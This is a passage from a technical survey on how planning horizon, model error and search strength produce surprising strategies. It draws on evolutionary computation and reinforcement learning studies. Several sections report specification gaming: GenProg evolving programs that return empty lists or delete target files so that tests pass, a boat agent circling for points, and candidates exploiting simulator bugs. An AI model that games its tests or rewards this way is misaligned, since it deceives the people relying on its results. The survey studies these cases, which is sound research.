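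$$L(\gamma) \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n$ is how many times the agent has sampled each action in each state. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities.

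The fraction before the plus sign is the loss from shortsighted planning, and it falls to zero when the planner uses the task's own discount. The rest is the loss from error, which shrinks with more data but grows with the planning horizon. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 100, and because $n$ is under a square root, the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to offset the increase. An agent with little data therefore does better planning over a shorter horizon than the task's own.

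A longer horizon increases the loss from model error in two ways. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) explains that errors accumulate along a planned trajectory, so a longer plan contains more of them. A longer horizon also gives the search more policies to choose from. Their number, $|\Pi_\gamma|$, rises from 1 when the planner considers only the immediate reward to as many as $|A|^{|S|}$, so the search has more chances to find a policy whose value the environment model overestimates.

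Arumugam and colleagues estimated this count in random environments with ten states and two actions, where 1,024 policies are possible. Their fitted curve rises gradually from 1 to about 20. With that curve, the shortest possible horizon is best according to the formula whenever $n$ is below 50,000. In their simulations, however, intermediate horizons did best when the agent had seen only 5 to 50 trajectories of ten steps each, and the best horizon lengthened as the data grew. The formula correctly predicts that more data favors longer horizons, but its estimates are far too pessimistic to use for choosing one.

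Arumugam and colleagues also tried making the planner assume that it would sometimes have to act at random. The planner then rates plans that depend on a precise sequence of moves lower, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the environment model's mistakes. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew. In a task where the agent had to land a simulated spacecraft, restricting it to simpler policies also helped.

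All three remedies shrink the set of policies that the planner considers. Arumugam and colleagues proved that, for any such restriction, the loss is at most the value lost by leaving out the best policy plus twice the largest prediction error in the set. Enlarging the set can only lower the first term and raise the second. In the warehouse, a planner that considers only the side door gives up 20 points and has a largest error of 3, so its loss is at most 26. With the top three routes the limit falls to 8, and with all five it rises to 150. The actual losses are 20, 0 and 60.

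Better knowledge lets a planner use more search. Khetarpal and colleagues blended a learner's own estimates of transition probabilities with a correct prior, which was the average of those probabilities across a family of related tasks. With the same amount of data, giving the prior more weight lengthened the best planning horizon and lowered the planning loss. An agent can also vary its horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how inaccurate its environment model is around each state and plans further ahead where the accumulated error is small. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

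### Longer lookahead in Atari games

If long plans are risky because of model error, looking further ahead should help when the environment model is perfect. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (Holland, Talvitie and Bowling, 2018) tested this in six Atari games. The agent used Dyna, an approach in which an agent learns from predicted experience as if it were real. It got about 100 predicted steps for every real step, and Holland and colleagues varied how these were divided, from 100 separate one-step predictions to a single run of 100 steps.

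With an exact copy of the game as the environment model, the one-step version scored worst in every game. In all but one game, it scored little better than an agent with no environment model that made more learning updates on its real experience. Longer runs did much better. Holland and colleagues concluded that an agent sees little new after a single step from a familiar state, so an environment model becomes useful when the agent follows it to unfamiliar states.

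They then replaced the perfect copy with a neural network trained on expert play. Runs of more than one step still gave the most benefit, although errors could make longer runs unreliable. The total number of predicted steps was fixed, so this experiment tested how to divide those steps into runs, not whether more search helps.

A learned environment model is also most likely to be wrong in unfamiliar states. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a trade-off this creates for a planner that corrects an existing policy. Its candidate plans have to be diverse enough to include a correction, but implausible actions take the environment model outside the data it learned from, where it makes errors that the search can exploit. The planner therefore samples plans close to what the policy would have done, which reduces the exploitation without eliminating it. This restriction probably also excludes some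 unanticipated strategies that would have worked, because a plan that nobody has thought of is likely to use actions that are rare in the data.

### Longer lookahead in simulated robots

*HaM-World* (2026) includes a more direct test on four simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged cheetah run. The planner samples 128 action sequences, predicts their results, samples again around the best 16, and repeats this for six rounds. It then carries out the first action and plans again from what it observes. The standard version looks 6 steps ahead. The test changed only this number and kept the trained weights.

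| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score (horizon) | Score at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −85.8% |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in every task. Planning 20 steps ahead took more than three times as long and lowered the score in three tasks out of four. *HaM-World* attributes this to prediction errors that compound over longer plans.

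Another explanation is that the planner sampled too few plans for the longer horizon. A 20-step plan has more than three times as many numbers to choose as a 6-step plan, but the planner still sampled 128 plans per round. Prediction errors at 20 steps only partly match the results. They were smallest in Cartpole Swingup, the one task that improved, but largest in Reacher Easy, where performance fell much less than in Finger Spin. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to increase the number of samples along with the horizon.

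A second test in *HaM-World* better isolates the effect of the environment model. In 600 scenarios, two systems received the same starting states and the same 64 candidate plans. The more accurate system ranked the best plan first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the other system and less than 2% for picking at random. Since both systems had the same candidates, the difference between them must come from how well they predicted the results.

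Looking further ahead can also help when predictions are poor. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first image of each episode and then relied on its own predictions succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked 5 steps ahead and 36% when it looked 30 steps ahead. With the shorter horizon, it compared the end of a brief imagined movement with a distant target, which gave it little guidance. The 30-step planner succeeded in 52% of episodes when it could also observe the real outcome after every step.

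### When accurate predictions still lead to bad plans

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a case in which a planner did not need the most accurate environment model available. Singh reproduced LeWorldModel, a method that learns an environment model from images, on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms joined by a door. The planner had to reach goals taken from recorded episodes, either 25 or 100 steps after the start. Singh compared three sets of trained weights, including the set released by the method's creators. In the table, an error of 1 is what a system would get by predicting that nothing moves.

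| Weights | Error one step ahead | Success at 25 steps | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier version | 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| Original authors' | 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

For near goals, the more accurate of the three versions of the model performed better. For distant goals, the least accurate version was by far the best. When the agent had only 50 steps to reach a distant goal, it finished farther away on average with either of the two more accurate versions than an agent that moved at random. More search made no difference in the one comparison Singh ran. With the original weights, the agent reached 42 of 50 near goals whether the planner did 10 rounds of refinement or 30.

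Singh could not explain why accuracy stopped mattering. The two versions that failed also used three past images, while the other version used one, and each result comes from a single training run and 50 episodes.

A follow-up, Singh's *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traces the failure to the planner's scoring rule. Singh first checked the predictions of the most accurate version. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the predictions' error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

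The system computes an embedding, a list of 192 numbers, from each image. The planner gave better scores to plans whose predicted final embedding was closer to the embedding of an image of the goal. The arena was about 192 units across, but the distance between embeddings stopped rising once two positions were about 80 units apart, and it fell beyond about 120 units. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore improve the score. Of the 37 failures at the longer distance, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had started.

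Singh replaced the scoring rule with a small network, trained on recorded episodes, that estimates how many steps separate two images. With the same predictions and search settings, success at 100 steps rose from 26% to 98%. The part of the environment model that predicts the next image had therefore not been the bottleneck.

Singh is the sole author of both papers, and the second uses the trained weights and test code from the first, so they are not independent. The second paper overturns the obvious reading of the first, but nobody else has confirmed either result here, and both concern a single simple environment.

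Accuracy also mattered when Singh applied the new learned scoring rule to the original authors' weights. Success at 100 steps rose from 14% to only 34%, while a simpler rule based on the agent's estimated position reached 70%. Singh's explanation is that, with these weights, predicted images drifted too far from real ones for the learned rule to score them reliably.

The new scoring rule also contains knowledge about the environment. For two positions equally far apart, it estimates 24% more steps if the wall lies between them, whereas the old rule gave a slightly shorter distance in that case. If an estimate of how many steps a journey takes counts as part of the environment model, the planner improved without searching more, because it gained knowledge that its old scoring rule lacked.

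### Which surprising plans work

These studies report scores, success rates and losses. None counted how many plans were surprising, and an engineer might have predicted many of them. But the way planners exploit model errors affects what happens to a surprising plan once the search finds it.

Suppose that, in the example with phantoms, another one in 1,000 plans is a discovery, worth 95, and the environment model predicts its value correctly. A planner that checks 5,000 plans has a 99% chance of finding at least one discovery and the same chance of finding a phantom. Because phantoms have the higher prediction, it picks a phantom 99% of the time, and the plan fails. If somebody corrects the predictions for the phantoms, the same search picks a discovery 99% of the time. The engineer is surprised about equally often in both cases, having foreseen neither the phantoms nor the discoveries.

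Searching harder with an inaccurate environment model produces surprising plans that fail in reality, and the model's accuracy determines which surprising plans work. Only the plans that work are unanticipated strategies in the strict sense, because the others don't score well in the real environment. But if plans are scored inside a simulation, whether learned or built by hand, a plan that exploits the simulation's errors also counts. For example, stopping the monsters from firing scored well in the learned simulation where Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers evolved.

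A search can also filter out phantoms by scoring every candidate plan in the real warehouse. Plans that fail there are discarded, whatever the environment model predicted, but the robot has to carry out each plan first, including the one that sends it onto the conveyor belt.

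## Case reports from evolutionary computation

Evolutionary algorithms score every candidate by running it, usually in a simulator and sometimes on real hardware. Researchers have long swapped stories about the strange designs these algorithms produce. Lehman and colleagues collected these stories through a call for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions, compiled a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes from them, and made everyone behind a selected submission a co-author. Most of the accounts are first-hand.

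### Faults in hand-built simulators

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots, built from small cells of muscle-like and supporting material, to travel across the ground. Their simulator advanced time in steps, with longer steps needing less computing. It used short steps for bodies with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable, and long steps for bodies with few.

Over the generations the robots shrank to a handful of cells. The simulation's time steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps without triggering collision detection. The physics engine then pushed the cells upward, and repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To stop this, the team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the rule for time steps.

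The algorithm varied the robots' bodies, and the simulator calculated how each body moved. Nothing in the algorithm represented time steps or collisions. The smaller bodies moved well and left more offspring.

Finding an exploit of this kind can take very little search. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to the arresting cable. The score penalised mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress.

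A designer can expect exploits without being able to predict which ones will occur. Sims (1994) warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Yet on his web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he describes the outtakes as showing "unexpected methods of cheating". Some of his swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic built up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

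### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and he first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they were long thin poles with heavy heads on top. They kicked their feet off the ground and fell head first, which swung their feet high into the air.

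This strategy is specification gaming that stayed within the simulation's laws of physics. It surprised a designer who had just closed one loophole and was trying to avoid another.

GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a candidate's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The test code gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so that candidate and all the others received perfect scores, though the programs were still broken.

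A programmer planning this cheat would need to know that the target files existed and how the test code behaved when they were missing. GenProg could find it without this information because running the candidate deleted the files, and the test code then ran without them.

### Thompson's circuit

A candidate tested on real hardware can have effects that no one wrote into a simulator. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, reports the first attempt to evolve a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell computed and how it connected to its neighbours.

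The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the waves the circuit had to time. Thompson writes that many people thought the task impossible.

He began with 50 random strings. To test one, a computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each tone $t$ to give a reading $i_t$, and the score was

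$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, by recombination and an average of 2.7 random changes per string.

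No circuit in the first generation could do the task. By generation 3,500 the best circuit's output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and about 250,000 trials. The algorithm sampled almost none of the $2^{1800}$ (about $10^{542}$) possible strings.

Thompson then froze as many cells as he could without harming the behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered, and several of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Freezing one of them severely degraded the circuit even though its own output was not connected to anything. He suspected these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

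He argues that designing such a circuit on paper would take a set of coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by restricting how components interact, which also rules out circuits like this one. The algorithm worked without equations because the chip itself produced the result of every interaction.

Lehman and colleagues point out that Thompson had hoped the search would succeed. He had set up the experiment so that the search could use physical behaviour that engineers normally exclude. But he could not foresee how the circuit would work, which makes this a good example of what Ronald and Sipper call unsurprising surprise.

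### The oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell's experiment, which produced the radio receiver that Boden mentions, ended up further from its purpose. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz, built from ten transistors and no capacitors (Bird and Layzell, *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*). The algorithm varied the settings of a grid of programmable switches that connected the transistors.

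Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a network, and preliminary runs that rewarded only the frequency and size of the oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore also rewarded a large output signal, even if it was just noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell do not give the population size or the number of generations, so readers can't calculate from their account how many circuits each run tried.

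Some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably but instead amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The test took 20 samples over two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The circuits used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. These tracks were connected to an open switch, which therefore had an extremely high resistance.

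The radio depended on both a loophole in the score and a physical effect that Layzell had not considered. In a simulator without radio waves, more search would not have produced it, and Bird and Layzell, like the critics Boden describes, think the same limit applies to simulated sensors in general. The switch settings in Layzell's search space were fixed, but their effects depended on other things in the room. One of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Even the circuits that met the goal were hard to explain. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected failed to oscillate.

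### Legitimate solutions that nobody had considered

Other surprises involve no fault. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits to fall back on after damage. They used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell. The cells were based on how much of the time each foot touched the ground, so one cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched it. The team assumed that this cell would stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

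Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small physical robots that drove towards a light. Each had two light sensors and two wheels, and the algorithm varied the strength of the connections between them. A well-known book by Valentino Braitenberg had already described a simple solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning in loops instead.

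Watson and Ficici investigated and found that an extremely large share of the possible connection strengths produces spinning, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny share. Spinning also kept working at high speeds, where the textbook design failed. The surprise is little evidence of a powerful search, because a few random samples would probably have included some form of spinning. The researchers did not expect it because a book had drawn their attention to a different part of the search space.

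An algorithm can also produce a solution that is new to the people running it but already known to others. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that several algorithms had arrived at designs that inventors had already patented.

### A scoring fault in Q*bert

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a basic evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. The algorithm evolved neural networks with about 1.7 million weights that chose joystick moves based on the last four screen images. In each round it made 798 variants by adding random noise to the current weights, played one episode with each, and used a weighted average of the best 50 as the starting point for the next round.

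In Q*bert, where the player hops between platforms, one run produced an agent that completed the first level and then seemed to jump around at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug, even after decades of play.

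Unlike most of the other anecdotes, this one includes results for individual runs, which show that the discovery was fragile. Of the three runs at the main setting, one averaged 263,242 points and the others 16,673 and 5,137. Even the best agent scored low in 22 of its 30 test episodes, depending on small differences in how the game began. No more than a fifth of the way through training, the best of the three runs averaged only 8,000, so the exploit appeared with longer search. But only one of the three runs produced it, and a rival evolution strategy with the same network and computing budget reached at most 12,775.

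### How much knowledge the designers had already supplied

Critics can fairly object to crediting search alone in these cases, because the designers had put a lot of knowledge into the encoding, the operators that vary candidates, the score and the simulator.

The two hardware experiments support them. Thompson's first attempts failed because his score only checked whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. He needed a score that rewarded very small improvements. Layzell's search likewise made no progress until he rewarded noise. In both cases the algorithm and the hardware could already express a solution, and the designer's understanding of the problem made the search likely to reach one.

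The encoding also limits which strategies a search can find. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a contest in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output units used an exponential function, which let it choose extremely distant squares. It evolved to make such a move immediately. Its opponents' programs enlarged their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. With a narrower range of outputs, the network could not have made that move however long the search ran.

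The objection is right that none of these searches started from nothing, but the designers' knowledge only made the strategies reachable and did not include the strategies themselves. The exponential function was there to give the network a broad range of moves, and the crashes were a by-product. Cheney's robots exploited an error in the simulator's physics, and Layzell had not planned for a radio. The variation was also blind, unlike in later systems where a language model proposes the changes.

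Thompson's circuit and Layzell's radio are the clearest evidence in evolutionary computation that blind search can exploit an affordance that neither the designer nor the algorithm had represented, because a real circuit produced every score. Cheney's robots are less clear evidence because they were scored in a simulator, and if the simulator counts as a model of the environment, they could be a case of searching hard with an inaccurate model. Campbell would add that the designers' own knowledge came from earlier trial and error, but that doesn't change the information available to the algorithm.

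### What anecdotes cannot show

Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. The stories cannot show how common it is, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. Ninety surprises would be one in a hundred runs if the people on the mailing lists had carried out 9,000 between them, but one in 100,000 if they had carried out 9 million. Researchers whose algorithms did just what they were meant to do also had no reason to answer the call for stories, and the organisers then kept the best ones. Lehman and colleagues themselves suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

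When a bug produces a surprising result, researchers tend to fix the bug, repeat the experiment and report only the final version, so such results are probably underrepresented in journals.

Anecdotes can also become exaggerated when retold, even in a collection that its organisers had fact-checked. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only at the specific temperature of the lab, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10°C range it was exposed to during evolution. When he moved the final population to a different part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another was within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Lehman and colleagues also describe a second Q*bert exploit, in which the agent jumps off the platform to lure an enemy to its death, and say that the game fails to count the lost life.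 In the account by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent does lose the life and then wins another with the points it earns, which would make the trick a clever use of the rules that involves no bug.

The biggest gap is that no case varies the searcher's knowledge while holding the amount of search fixed. The call for stories went to people who work on digital evolution, so nearly every story involves blind search. The stories show that blind search can produce unanticipated strategies, but not whether a system with a richer model of its environment would produce more. A test using Thompson's task would give a second algorithm a model of the chip's physics and the same 250,000 trials, and ask engineers beforehand to list the circuits they expected from each algorithm.

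## Surprising behaviour learned by trial and error in reinforcement learning

Like evolution, model-free reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the agent has tried it and been rewarded. Exploration must therefore produce either the strategy itself or a rewarded step towards it.

The warehouse robot, for instance, opens the hatch once in 100 million tries if it picks each of the eight motor moves at random from ten options. Suppose the robot also uses the first four moves to lift a parcel, which already earns a reward, and training has raised the probability of each of those moves to 90%. The robot now opens the hatch about once in 15,000 tries, although nobody has rewarded it for touching the hatch. If opening the hatch also earns a reward, learning can raise the other four moves to 90%, and the robot then opens the hatch 43% of the time.

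### A boat that stopped racing

An agent needs much less luck to find a strategy that earns reward at nearly every step. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

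Each target gives points as soon as the boat hits it, so the agent could earn points for a first crude turn and for every improvement in its timing. OpenAI does not report how long the training took or how many runs ended this way.

DeepMind (2020) treats the case as an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal. The rewards for hitting targets changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. A planner with a perfect copy of the game would have had the same reason to circle, because circling scores more than finishing the course normally. A more detailed model of the game would not have led the agent back to racing, since the fault was in the rewards.

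### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe a case where the surprising behaviour came much later in training. They put two teams of one to three agents in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

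An episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. After that, the hiders earned 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the arena, but they got no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents learned by playing against each other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method.

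| Stage | New behaviour | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, as a shelter | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers climb into the shelter with a ramp | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the arena | About 110 million |
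| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so box surfing and the hiders' response to it surprised them. After ramp defence appeared, it took about 270 million more episodes for box surfing to emerge, more than twice as long as it took to reach ramp defence. Someone who stopped training at 300 million episodes would probably have reported four stages.

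Surfing works because the movement action applies a force to the agent even when it isn't touching the ground. If an agent stands on a box, grabs it and moves, the box moves too. The designers had supplied all of these actions but overlooked what they could do in combination, much as the warehouse engineer overlooked that the fan could blow the hatch open.

The physics and the reward rule stayed the same throughout, but each team's behaviour changed which strategies earned the other team reward. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, because the competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other. While seekers could still carry a ramp to the shelter, surfing gained them little extra. By the time the hiders had locked the ramps away, the seekers had already practised climbing ramps and grabbing boxes. This probably made surfing much easier to discover by chance, as lifting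 parcels did for the robot and its hatch.

In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from the seekers. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders instead learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers could not yet move, and to trap them there with boxes. The researchers write that this was "completely surprising to us". The hiders had found a legitimate solution that the designers had not considered, rather than exploiting a bug in the simulator.

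### Changing the game and the scale of training

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in simpler versions of hide-and-seek. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages. With one agent per team and no walls, the agents reached only two stages, with hiders running away and using boxes as movable shields.

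The researchers attribute these results to reduced randomness in training. But removing the walls also took away something hiders could build against, so the experiment changed what agents could do in the arena as well as how much it varied. Under either explanation, the surprising stages depended on more than the amount of training.

Small changes to the task could also keep agents from learning a strategy. In another variant, food reappeared at random inside a central square, and hiders did best with a fort big enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one after 15 billion samples when the square's sides were one-sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were one-fifth as long. At one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

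Baker and colleagues tested the effect of scale by varying the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the networks. At the standard size of 64,000 chunks of ten steps, training reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of episodes needed, but training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 chunks.

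The researchers also varied what the critic could see. The critic is a network that estimates future rewards during training, and the agents don't use it when they play. It normally saw the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When the researchers restricted it to what the agents could see, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps, given the same amount of computation.

This comes close to varying understanding while holding search fixed. However, a better-informed critic also selects more accurately among the behaviours that exploration produces, and selection strength is part of search power. Both the batch-size test and the critic test used ramp defence as their endpoint, so neither measured how scale or information affected box surfing, the stage that surprised the researchers.

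In another comparison, the researchers replaced competition with curiosity, rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited. The agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted towards novelty, but substantially less when rotations, velocities and the agents' other observations counted too. This kind of exploration therefore produced much interaction with the boxes only when the researchers already knew which features of the arena were interesting.

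### When random exploration is enough

If each step offers $A$ actions and an episode lasts $T$ steps, there are $A^T$ possible action sequences. If only one of them earns a reward, a learner may have to try about half of them for an even chance of finding it. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked why standard methods that explore at random still often succeed, in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*.

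They analysed a very simple learner called Greedy Over Random Policy. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the episode ends. It repeats this $m$ times and averages the total rewards. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. In total it needs $T^2A^k m$ steps of experience, which can also be written as $T^2A^{k+\log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

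$$H = \min_k\,(k+\log_A m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the learner at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Roughly, $H$ is how many steps ahead the learner must search exhaustively if it judges later steps by acting at random.

In the hatch example, $A=10$, $T=8$ and $k=1$. If only the complete chain earns a reward, a random continuation after a correct first move succeeds once in 10 million tries. The robot needs about 6 million continuations for each option, so $H$ is just under 8 and training takes about 4 billion moves.

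Suppose instead that every correct move earns a point, whatever the other moves are. With random continuations, the total then averages 1.7 points after a correct first move and 0.7 after a wrong one. Ten continuations per option are enough to distinguish these averages, so $H$ is at most 2 and training takes no more than 6,400 moves. Awarding all the points at the end of the episode would make no difference, because every continuation runs to the end.

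Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state and transition in 155 deterministic environments (67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen benchmark and 33 grid worlds), with episodes limited to between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 of these environments, a learner could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest expected reward if all later actions were random. The table shows whether PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in environments with and without this property.

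| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy choice after random play is optimal** | 80 | 24 |
| **It is not optimal** | 15 | 36 |

The full effective-horizon formula was 86% accurate at predicting whether PPO would succeed, compared with 61% for always predicting success. Its estimates of the training needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amounts and were typically within a factor of about 31. For DQN, a method that learns the long-run value of each action, the formula was also 86% accurate, but two older measures reached 85% and always predicting success would have scored 75%. The researchers chose each cut-off to give the best accuracy on the same environments, so the accuracy figures are probably somewhat inflated.

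These figures measure success, and no one counted how often the learned behaviour was surprising. When the effective horizon is short, random exploration can find the best policy, whether or not anyone expects that policy. Designers would struggle to use the effective horizon as a warning, because calculating it requires a complete table of the environment. The measure also leaves out generalisation, in which a network applies what worked in one state to similar states. The analysis doesn't cover hide-and-seek, because its layouts are random and its opponents keep changing.

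Knowledge affects the effective horizon by changing how the learner explores. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced random exploration with pre-trained policies in 82 environments and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the resulting change in training time. A policy that already makes useful moves likely shortens the horizon, and reinforcement learning of language models starts from such a policy.

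### What a "model-free" agent can contain

A network trained with PPO may still hold predictive information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a policy that encodes an approximate model of its environment.

Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action there, or a set of alternative sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

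The proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a warehouse door is stuck and opens on 30% of shoves. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure can extract it from the robot in four steps:

1. Give the robot a goal with two alternatives. It must shove the door 100 times, returning to it after each attempt, and the door must open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times.
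2. Require a different opening action for each alternative, so that the robot's first action reveals which one it has chosen.
3. Repeat the question with $r$ rising from 0 to 100. A perfect robot will first bet on "more than $r$", then switch to "at most $r$" when that becomes more likely.
4. Read off the switching point, which is close to 30, and divide by 100.

The same procedure works for every state, action and outcome, and it needs only the agent's choices. If $p$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat p$ is the extracted estimate, then

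$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.3$, $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the upper limit on the error is about 0.07. This limit shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. But for an outcome that happens once in 1,000 tries, the limit is almost five times the outcome's probability for the same $n$ and $\delta$. An agent can therefore meet this standard and still know nothing about a rare glitch that a surprising strategy might exploit.

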